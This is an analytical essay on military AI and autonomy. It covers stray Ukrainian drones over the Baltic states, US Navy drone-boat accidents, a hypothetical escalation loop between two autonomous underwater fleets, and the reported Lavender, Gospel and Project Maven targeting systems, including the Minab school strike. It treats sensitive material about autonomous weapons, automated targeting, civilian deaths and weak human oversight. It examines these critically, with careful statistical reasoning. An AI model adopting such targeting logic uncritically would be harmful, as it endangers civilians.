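A stray strike drone is dangerous even if nobody sent it to attack the country it enters, as the explosion at the Latvian oil depot showed. So a government needs a much higher threshold for treating a drone as an attack than for shooting it down. Suppose an unnecessary interception does 1 unit of harm, mostly from using up the missile and the risk of falling debris, and letting a dangerous drone through does 20. The government should then shoot if the probability that the drone is dangerous is above 1 / (1 + 20), or about 5%. The threshold for a strike on the country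 that supposedly sent the drone should be close to certainty.

On 19 May an F-16 shot down a drone with one missile, and the wreck fell several hundred metres from a house. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said the drone had not been directed at Estonia and immediately contacted his Ukrainian counterpart, according to WTOP's *The Baltic flank is now a live escalation zone* (2026). Ukraine apologised, and Estonia's security service opened a criminal investigation. Each NATO government sets its own rules for firing. Romania's pilots had permission to fire over Galați but could not without endangering civilians.

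The assumption that an intruder is lost will sometimes be wrong. In September 2025 Poland counted 19 breaches of its airspace in one night, and NATO shot down Russian drones over a member state for the first time. Mint reports that Russia has been testing NATO's defences with drones and missiles that could pass for strays. *Russian hybrid attacks ramp up across Europe* (Nerozzi, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Lithuania said it had found explosives on a Russian drone shot down by NATO jets. Explosives are weak evidence of intent, because a stray strike drone would carry them too. Baltic officials also worry that Russia might stage an attack with captured Ukrainian drones. The more real strays there are, the easier it would be to pass off such an attack as another stray.

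Quick attribution can also wrongly blame an enemy. When an S-300 air-defence missile killed two farm workers in Przewodów, Poland, in November 2022, Ukrainian officials and several news organisations at first suggested it was Russian, although Ukraine had fired it. Russia treats the stray drones as proof that the Baltic states let Ukraine attack from their territory, which all three deny. Russia may believe this claim or merely find it useful, but a drone that reaches Russia from the direction of Latvia is poor evidence that someone launched it there.

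### The US Navy's drone boats

Several accounts blame AI for accidents with the US Navy's drone boats, mostly on thin evidence. In May 2025 the Navy was launching 30 boats when more than a dozen rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* and quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The drifting boats were a hazard to other vessels, and crews were towing them ashore until nine the next morning. The boats used Lattice, command software made by the arms company Anduril. Four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the configuration was immediately corrected and vetted. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X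 tests* reports that Anduril blamed a software fault and said it was fixed before testing resumed.

On 23 June 2025 a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water, and he declined medical attention. The Navy's preliminary finding was that the vessel had received an "inadvertent command", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Navy did not answer when the outlet asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused it.

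In a test the next month, one boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, another boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats were made by two rivals, Saronic and BlackSea. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, cites one unnamed person with direct knowledge who blamed both the capsizing and the collision on human error and software failures, including failed communication between onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software.

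OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), a machine-written entry in an incident database, calls these malfunctions "AI-related". *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) describes a "rogue drone" that escaped human control for three minutes before the support boat capsized. Neither detail appears in the Navy's statement or the Reuters report. A vessel under tow isn't steering itself, and a stray command can start an engine without any AI. The July collision is a better candidate for a failure of autonomous navigation, since one boat did not avoid another. But it is still unclear whether the moving boat's sensors missed the stalled one, its software failed to react, or an operator made a mistake.

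All these accidents involved friendly forces. If a boat suddenly accelerated towards a foreign warship, it would look like an attack, and the warship's crew might have only seconds to decide whether to fire. Holding fire can also be the wrong choice. In November 2013 a malfunctioning drone hit the cruiser USS Chancellorsville off California, injuring two sailors and causing $30 million in damage. The Navy's report recommended action against the captain and three of the crew for not doing enough to stop it, according to Claims Journal's *Human Error Partly to Blame for Naval Drone Crash* (2014).

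The Navy has since moved from tests to combat. In July 2026 US forces used three of Saronic's Corsair boats to strike a maintenance facility at the Bandar Abbas naval base in Iran, and a BlackSea boat took part in its first live-fire exercise, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). By October the Navy's second-ranking officer was arguing for drone boats as one made its first deployment, according to Seck's *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* (2026). Hitting a fixed target shows that a boat can reach a place, but it is little evidence of how the boat would behave among unfamiliar ships.

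### Two fleets under water

Underwater vehicles have to do more on their own than boats or aircraft. An Anduril employee quoted by the Australian outlet EX2 says these vehicles lose their primary sensors, their ability to determine their position, and the human supervision that most uncrewed systems have.

A hypothetical scenario from the legal literature shows how two such fleets could start shooting even though neither state wants a fight. States A and B have built and tested their vehicles separately, and neither has planned for an encounter with another uncrewed fleet. A's vehicles detect B's just outside A's territorial sea.

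| Step | What the vehicles do | Why the rule looks defensive in isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | A's vehicles move slowly closer | A coastal state wants to know what is near its waters |
| Active sonar | A's vehicles send out sound pulses to learn about B's signatures and weapons | It is better to identify a craft before deciding anything about it |
| Jamming | B's vehicles respond to an adversary's sonar with noise | Noise hides them from a possible attacker and injures nobody |
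| Warning shots | A's vehicles treat jamming as hostile and fire near its source | A warning gives the other side a chance to leave |
| Missiles | B's vehicles fire on whatever shoots in their direction, and sink A's vehicles | Returning fire is ordinary self-defence |

From the sonar onwards, each response is stronger than the action that provoked it. If either fleet had a rule to respond at the same level or lower, the exchange would stop. B's vehicles could move away from the sonar, for example, or A's could withdraw when jammed and report later. One state can therefore stop the escalation without an agreement, though its rivals might then learn that they can drive its vehicles off with noise.

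Two of the rules also depend on doubtful evidence. B's vehicles would jam whether they were hiding or preparing an attack, so the jamming should barely change A's estimate of B's intent. A warning shot works only if the other side recognises it as a warning. A human crew might, but B's software has no category for warning shots, only one for being shot at.

The threshold formula suggests that both fleets should be very slow to fire. With no crew aboard, missing a real threat may mean losing only the vehicle. If a mistaken shot is 1,000 times as bad because it could start a war, the threshold is 1,000 / 1,001, or 99.9%. A state might set it lower if the vehicle guarded something more valuable, such as a crewed submarine.

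Ordinary testing could easily miss the problem. If A tests its vehicles against crewed ships that turn away after a warning shot, no test will end in missile fire. To find the loop, A would have to test against an opponent that follows B's rules, which B keeps secret. A could still test against many invented opponents, including aggressive ones, which would probably expose the rule that treats jamming as hostile.

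A person could intervene if the vehicles had a connection to shore. According to a company press release in Seapower, *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026), a seabed sonar at the exercise repeatedly detected an intruding underwater vehicle, and within seconds a Navy operator saw it on a screen and could act. Two fleets far from such a network would have no operator who could intervene. The same legal literature includes the hypothetical case of a single fleet that fires by mistake because of a design flaw or sabotage, and Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, examines whether such "unintended engagements" breach international law.

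### Limits, signals and hotlines

**Geographic limits.** Designers can program a vehicle to turn back or shut down at a boundary, but the software compares the boundary with the vehicle's estimated position. A spoofed drone may be over Latvia while its software still places it inside the limit. A buffer protects against drift for a limited time. With the accelerometer error used earlier, a drone flying parallel to a border 5 km away could cross it after about 17 minutes if the error pushed it that way and was not corrected. Pevkur has asked Ukraine to keep its routes as far from NATO territory as possible, but a longer route uses more fuel and may pass more Russian defences. A limit on flight time does not depend on position, so spoofing cannot defeat it, but it restricts only how far the drone flies, not its direction.

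**Behaviour after losing the link.** A boat that stops when it loses contact with its operators can endanger other vessels, as the boats that idled in May 2025 did. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop. It needs an accurate position to fly home, and if it ditches, it may drop a warhead on someone. Disarming the warhead when the position estimates disagree would make strays less dangerous, but it would also let Russia disarm a drone by jamming it, so Ukraine has a strong reason to refuse. Ukraine is instead fitting newer drones with antennas that filter out false signals, and with cameras and inertial backups, according to Defense News. This should reduce strays while still allowing the attack to continue, but the backups have the weaknesses described earlier, especially over water.

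A strike drone that broadcast its identity would help Russian air defences find it. It could instead reply only to coded queries, as military aircraft do, but Ukraine would have to share the codes with its neighbours, and a captured drone might also give the right reply. Silence would still be weak evidence of hostility, as it was for the Tornado whose transponder had failed. Underwater vehicles have even more reason to stay silent, because they usually need to avoid detection.

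**Hotlines.** Pevkur's contact with his Ukrainian counterpart came after the shootdown. Notice before each raid would be more useful to Estonia, but giving it would risk leaking Ukraine's plans. Ukraine has agreed to station specialists in Lithuania, which may help. A call between enemies is harder to believe, and a hotline could not have stopped the underwater exchange, which might have been over before either government heard of it. A hotline could still keep the surviving vehicles from firing again and A from retaliating. For A to believe it, B might have to hand over its vehicles' logs, which would reveal the rules that determine when its fleet fires.

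## Lavender: scoring people as suspected fighters in Gaza

After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence officers reportedly used a program called Lavender to score people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The program based its scores on indirect signs of membership, such as people's contacts, addresses and phones. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its sister publication Local Call revealed the program in April 2024, in an investigation that Transcend Media Service republished as *‘Lavender’* (2024). Their account came from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and the Israeli military disputes much of it.

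### What Lavender reportedly did

According to these officers, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost every one of them from 1 to 100. Its developers supplied data on people already known as operatives of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned which features those people had in common, then looked for the same features in everyone else. Officers chose the rating above which a person became a potential target.

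Human Rights Watch (2024) believes Lavender used "positive unlabeled learning", a method that an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described in a 2023 lecture. The method has only suspected fighters as labelled examples and treats everyone else as an unsorted mixture, whereas an ordinary classifier would learn from confirmed fighters and confirmed civilians. It can work well if the known fighters resemble the unknown ones. That resemblance is doubtful here, because a senior officer told +972 that before the war Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives, the people Lavender was meant to find.

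According to a Washington Post investigation published in late 2024, people could score higher if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequently changed their address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files.

Gospel, a separate system known in Hebrew as Habsora, proposed buildings and other sites as targets, such as tunnels, rocket positions and the family homes of suspected militants. Human Rights Watch also lists "power targets", civilian structures that the military reportedly attacked to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. Gospel and Lavender overlapped. The Post describes Gospel as an umbrella system that drew on estimates from many algorithms, and a house could become a target because Lavender had flagged someone who lived there. A third tool, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked phones and alerted officers when a flagged person entered a particular place,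 often the family home.

A high score does not prove that a person is a lawful target. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told The Guardian that a lawful target is a member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or someone who takes a direct part in hostilities. But Hamas also governed Gaza, so a ministry clerk or a civil defence worker could have close ties to Hamas without meeting either condition. Human Rights Watch points out that the laws of war presume people to be civilians, while a system like this ranks a whole population by suspicion. Even when the person is a fighter, a commander must weigh the expected harm to bystanders, which the score does not measure.

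### The disputed facts

| Question | +972's sources | Israeli military | Washington Post's sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A machine-learning program that rates nearly everyone in Gaza | A database for cross-referencing intelligence | An algorithmic program that scores how likely people are to be militants |
| How many people did it flag? | About 37,000 at its peak | Denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack | No total |
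| How often was it wrong? | About 10% of the time, according to a check of several hundred flagged people | No error rate; says its tools have made targeting more accurate | No rate for Lavender |
| How closely did people check? | About 20 seconds for a junior suspect, to confirm that he was male | Analysts must independently verify each target | From three minutes to five hours, but sometimes no corroboration at all |

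The IDF does not deny that a tool exists, but it disputes accounts of what the tool does. Four days after +972's report, a spokesman defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information on alleged Hamas targets, according to UPI (2024). The IDF says it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which the speaker described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the IDF had first used in Gaza in 2021. But the lecture is not evidence of how officers used such a tool after October 2023. The IDF may also be distinguishing between proposing a suspect and identifying a terrorist, which would make its denial much narrower than it sounds.

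*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) considers the early reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect" and argues that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. It cites the Post's investigation, which supports this view only in part, because it reports a change in the rules for corroboration rather than a confidence level. Before the war, a Lavender prediction needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate it, and the requirement fell to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained colleagues sometimes attacked people with no corroboration, and another person said that at times the only check was that the target was male, which matches +972's account. The range of three minutes to five hours for reviews covers recommendations from both Gospel and Lavender, so it doesn't rule out much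 shorter checks on junior suspects.

The military's statement of what its directives require and the officers' accounts of what they did could both be accurate if officers ignored the directives or met them with only a very brief check. The two press investigations support each other less than they seem to if some of the same officers spoke to both.

No outsider has been able to examine the model, its training data or the thresholds that officers set from day to day. No one has independently established how many of the 37,000 people the military attacked, or how many of those attacked were fighters. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

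### What "90% accurate" leaves open

Take an invented population of 1,000,000 people, of whom 2% are fighters. This is an illustration of the arithmetic and not a reconstruction of Lavender. A classifier catches 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. There are 20,000 fighters, and it flags 18,000 of them. It also flags 49,000 of the other 980,000 people. The share of flagged people who are fighters is

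18,000 / (18,000 + 49,000) ≈ 27%

So 67,000 people are flagged, and about 73% of them are not fighters. Someone selling the classifier could still call it 90% accurate, because it finds 90% of the fighters, or even 94.9% accurate, because it classifies 949,000 of the million people correctly.

The 90% that +972 reported seems to be a different and more useful measure. According to its sources, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had flagged and found that it was right about 90% of them. This kind of check already reflects the base rate, so the 27% does not apply to Lavender. On the simplest reading, Lavender wrongly flagged about 3,700 of the 37,000 people.

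That reading needs several assumptions, and sampling error is the smallest problem with it. With 300 people in the sample, a 90% result has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way, which would put the number wrongly flagged between roughly 2,400 and 5,000. The definition of a correct answer matters far more. The staff reportedly checked for "affiliation with Hamas", but +972 also describes the remaining 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing, which is a different test. If 90 of every 100 flagged people had some affiliation with Hamas, but 30 of those 90 were clerks and civil defence workers, the check would give 90% even though 40 of the 100 were civilians. If the checkers also relied on the same phone records as the program, they would have repeated some of its mistakes.

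### Lowering the threshold

The sample also applies only to the threshold in force when the staff took it. A senior officer told +972 that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors were shouting for more targets. The figure of 37,000 was a peak, and the number changed with the definition of a Hamas operative. Under a broad definition, he said, the program began to flag police officers and civil defence staff.

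The invented population shows how much this can matter. The middle row below shows the results for the classifier already described, and the other two rows show invented results for the same classifier at a stricter and a looser setting.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 980 | 91% |
| Middle | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
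| Low | 19,200 | 78,400 | 20% |

A sample taken at the high threshold would show the program to be right about 90% of the time. If officers then moved to the middle threshold, they would add 8,000 fighters and about 48,000 other people, while still believing the program was 90% accurate. Moving from the middle to the low threshold would add 30,600 people, only about 4% of them fighters. These steps would reduce the number of missed fighters from 10,000 to 2,000 and then to 800. A commander who fears another attack may want that, but the number of people wrongly flagged for each additional fighter rises steeply because the clearest cases are already on the list.

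Checking that the target is male could remove some of these errors, but not those where the target is a male civilian. If half of the 49,000 people wrongly flagged at the middle threshold were women, the check would remove 24,500 errors and raise the share of fighters from 27% to about 42%.

### How proxies mark groups of civilians

The traits reportedly used as proxies for membership are also common among civilians, especially in certain groups. +972's sources named police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people with a phone that an operative had once owned. A militant's brother, for example, may call him often simply because they are family. The program would therefore repeatedly flag people from the same families and occupations.

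The training data may have made this worse. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, loosely labelled as Hamas operatives. A program that learns from such examples will give high scores to other people who communicate like civil defence workers.

War also changes how well a proxy identifies fighters. Suppose that 2% of the population are fighters, and that in peacetime 40% of fighters but only 2% of other people change phones within a few months. A phone change then raises the probability that someone is a fighter from 2% to about 29%. Suppose that after months of bombing the figures are 60% and 50%. A phone change now raises the probability only to about 2.4%. A program that still used the peacetime weight would count phone changes as strong evidence against half of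 the civilian population. It is unknown whether Lavender's developers corrected for this, but the sources said Palestinians were constantly changing phones during the war.

The military can also bomb the wrong person when Lavender has classified a phone's original owner correctly. The senior officer said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the military then bombed that person at home. Because the score may have been right about the original owner, better training data would not have prevented these mistakes. The military would have needed to check who was carrying the phone.

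### The model and the commanders' rules

Much of the reported harm came from rules set by people rather than by a classifier. +972's sources said that in earlier wars the military attacked only senior commanders in their homes, but that after 7 October it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target and struck them at home with their families. They said it used unguided bombs on junior suspects to save more expensive ones. Two sources said it allowed the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative. The IDF says that it assesses each strike individually and does not attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

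A hypothetical example can separate the harm caused by the model's errors from the harm caused by the rules for strikes. Suppose 100 strikes each hit a house containing one flagged man and ten civilians, and everyone inside dies. If 90 of the flagged men are fighters, 1,010 civilians die, including the ten men flagged in error. A perfect classifier would have prevented ten strikes and 110 of those deaths, or 11%. The other 900 civilians would still have died under the rules. If only 27 of the flagged men are fighters, a perfect classifier would have prevented 803 of 1,073 civilian deaths, or 75%. The model's share of the harm therefore depends heavily on its error rate, which outsiders do not know and which depends partly on the threshold officers chose.

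Legal and AI experts interviewed in a follow-up by +972 Magazine held human decisions responsible. That seems right about blame, but the software also made targeting on this scale possible. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and the new system produced 100 a day, about 730 times the old rate. A rule that made tens of thousands of junior operatives targets would have had little effect if officers had needed to investigate each one by hand. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, likewise concludes that the evidence suggests the purpose was speed more than accuracy.

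One of the officers who defended the system said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, because anger could skew a person's judgement of who is a fighter, while a program applies its criteria consistently. But the people whose judgement he distrusted also set the score threshold and the number of civilians they would accept killing.

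Some of the harm may have come from other software. The Washington Post describes a tool that estimated how full buildings in northern Gaza were by counting the phones connected to a nearby cell tower and dividing that count by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result was 25% or less, the tool showed a green light, and the building could go to a commander for a decision. If half of 100 residents are children without phones and half of the adults' phones have run out of power, the tool counts 25 phones and shows green even though all 100 people are at home. A commander who relied on it could sincerely believe he was obeying a strict limit on civilian deaths.

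Lavender's part in the total death toll is even harder to establish because accounts of the timing differ. Officers reportedly received approval to rely on its lists about two weeks into the war, but one source said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. The Post reports that the early strikes drew on a target bank compiled over many years, and that the military turned to Gospel when the bank ran low. If those accounts are right, many of the deaths in the first weeks came from strikes on targets that Lavender had not identified.

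## Project Maven: from Somalia to the school strike in Minab

Unlike Lavender, which scored people, the Pentagon's AI program Project Maven deals mostly with objects and places. Its software picks out vehicles, people and buildings in images and shows them, alongside other intelligence, to military staff, who designate some of them as targets.

### From an image to a target

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes two main parts of Project Maven. Computer vision software learns from large amounts of drone video and other images to recognise objects, and a single display brings all the data together. Google was the Pentagon's first partner on the program but left in 2018 after protests about its work on targeting. Palantir, a data analytics company, took its place and makes the display, called the Maven Smart System.

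When a drone films a road, an algorithm may mark a shape in the video as a vehicle without identifying who is inside. Maven's display shows this detection alongside radar, satellite images and written reports. It draws on more than 150 data inputs, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that the system can also suggest possible targets, help staff rank them, and work out the fuel and munitions for a strike. Staff plan by clicking and dragging in one program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

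How much human review a target gets depends on its type. A commander may have only minutes to decide about a moving vehicle. Deliberate targets, which staff select in advance, are usually fixed sites. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, has built up a list of them over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers look at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. An optional step called target vetting checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Commanders then decide what to strike.

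The United States used Maven on a large scale in the war it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 3,000 in the first days. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Nobody has published how many targets Maven proposed or how many of them people rejected, so it is impossible to tell how often human review changed anything.

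Accounts conflict on the role of Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. The Decoder writes that Claude worked inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Albergotti describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. The figure of 1,000 is close to the total number of targets struck that day, so The Decoder may have attributed the whole system's output to Claude. However, identifying points of interest is not clearly separate from creating targets, since a point of interest can become a target once a person approves it.

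### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away a farm worker named Barakat was going home from an olive press with two friends. Most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

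On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to infer that it was a threat. A car near a raid might carry reinforcements or people going home, and detecting it does not show which. If Maven had missed the car too, the commander might never have attacked it. The software may therefore have contributed to two deaths through a detection that any accuracy test would count as a success. What else the commander knew, such as how the vehicle was moving, is not public.

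### Somalia before and after December 2017

Maven also arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, a base in Somalia used by US special forces fighting the insurgent group Al Shabaab. Shabibi's article, a joint investigation by the monitoring group Airwars and the news site The Intercept, compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The figures below come from a summary of the investigation, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from the other rows.

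| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If strikes had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 came from more strikes and 19 from deadlier ones.

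The second part is statistically weak. The shares in the last row correspond to roughly 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153. If the true share had not changed, a gap at least this large would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time. Airwars also depends on reports from a country where reporting is difficult, and a change in coverage could move either figure.

The number of strikes did rise, but an obvious alternative explanation to Maven is that the rules for strikes had been loosened. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed those requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also came to use private contractors more. Axadle's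 *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* summarises an investigation of 884 air operations in those countries, which likewise links civilian casualties to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm commanders may accept.

Later events also suggest that policy mattered more than software. *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault*, in The Nation, counts 219 US attacks in Somalia in Trump's first term and 51 in Joe Biden's four years. The Pentagon still had Maven under Biden, so a president can evidently reduce strikes with the software in place. Maven may still have had an effect under Trump, since finding more targets faster is one of its purposes, and looser rules would have let officers act on more of what it found.

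The first models also performed poorly, according to Manson, with a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. It is unclear whether they mostly missed objects or reported ones that did not exist, and only the second kind of error would directly add false targets. The figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, which is a reason to worry about the rules as much as the models.

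A good test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and the investigation, by its own account, cannot establish AI's role. A monthly count of strikes would help a little, because Maven could not have caused any rise that came after the rules changed but before December 2017. These objections do not refute Shabibi's narrower claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but gave no figures for Somalia. The article includes no response from the Pentagon.

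### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to NDTV's account of the Bloomberg investigation, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, while the Associated Press (2026) reported in July only that at least one US missile had struck it. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

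The death toll is also uncertain. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilians killed and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) at least 175. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers. Later counts are lower and more detailed. In April, Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). The news outlet Drop Site gave the same total after interviewing witnesses, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), and a UN mission reported 157. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. The later figures look more reliable, although some may share the prosecutor's list as a source.

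The school had once been part of the base. Satellite images from 2013 show one compound. By 2016, a fence separated the school from the rest of the compound, and the school had its own entrance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had a website and was active on social media, according to Air Force Times. Images from December 2025, about two months before the attack, showed dozens of people who seemed to be playing in the yard.

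The American target record still described the site as an IRGC facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and logged them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. GAO flagged long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its record.

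NDTV cites a June report in The New York Times that the officials who chose targets relied on seven-year-old satellite images in which the school was not visible. This is odd, because the school's walls and playground were there by 2018 and should have shown up in an image from 2019. Either the images were older than reported, or they showed the school and nobody recognised it. In the second case, newer images alone might not have been enough.

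### How the target got through

CNN reported in July that the targeting system had marked some Iranian target records with warnings that the information was years out of date and needed checking. A senior officer had to approve such a target before it went on the list. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that three sources told CNN senior commanders approved some of these targets anyway. Two of the three attributed this to haste and said it contributed directly to the strike on the school.

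The rush also determined which records analysts checked. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian summary of the CNN report, says they first updated records for mobile targets and the sites that most threatened US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. They had mostly finished these before the first bombs fell, but the records for many fixed sites were still more than ten years old. The workload had also just grown. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that hundreds of new locations were added to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack.

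The table sets out the points at which someone could have caught the error.

| Check | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|
| Correcting the database | The 2019 note stayed in a separate tool |
| Updating records before the war | Analysts left many fixed sites until last and did not reach them all |
| Warnings on old records | Senior commanders approved some targets despite them |
| Target vetting (optional) | It is unclear whether anyone requested it |
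| Review in the last 24 to 48 hours | It is unclear what the reviewers saw |
| Review by a civilian-harm specialist (optional) | No specialist looked at the site |

The last check had become much less likely because the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90%. CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. A specialist with a current image might well have found the school, but with more than 1,000 targets on the first day, even a team of ten might not have reviewed that target.

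A preliminary inquiry in March found the United States responsible for the strike, and the military opened a formal investigation. According to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times, investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI had contributed to the attack. Officials said in October that the report had been nearly complete for months, and that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing and that there were "no updates to announce at this time". The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published the report since then. The House and Senate have each drafted provisions to force its release.

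Almost everything known about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may be protecting themselves or their part of the system. Analysts have reason to blame hurried commanders, and commanders to blame old data or software.

### People or software

Former officers and people familiar with the campaign, interviewed by Albergotti, blame the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They say analysts failed to notice changes in satellite images, and missed public information about the school or did not enter it in the database. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than people can, and even an internet search could have found the school.

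His article appeared in March, before the CNN and Bloomberg reports, but most of it holds up. Nobody has produced evidence that a program classified the school as a naval base. People classified it, probably correctly at the time, and others left the label in place. NDTV's headline overstates AI's role by saying an AI kill chain was "behind" the strike, since Bloomberg reported only that over-reliance on AI contributed.

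Some personnel over-relied on Maven by expecting it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence, for reasons that remain unclear. Palantir told Bloomberg that neither the data in the system nor the detection of faulty intelligence was its responsibility, and that nothing showed its software had failed. If both accounts are right, staff relied on a check that did not exist. The mistake is understandable, because a program that merges 150 inputs seems likely to detect conflicts between them.

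Bloomberg's account is hard to reconcile with CNN's, in which the targeting system did carry warnings about old records, but the two may describe different people. Senior commanders may have waived the warnings, while staff further down saw an approved target and assumed that someone or something had checked it. If so, better software would help the staff who were waiting for a warning, but not the commanders who had decided to ignore one.

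Critics of military AI put more weight on speed. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story made with the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional analyst who has three minutes to review the evidence against a suspect and skips part of it. The story illustrates the worry but isn't evidence for it, and Minab happened differently. The target there was a building that had been in the database for years, so there was no risk of it getting away. Maven made it easier to produce a very long list of targets, but speed mattered in Minab because the Trump administration wanted that list by a fixed date.

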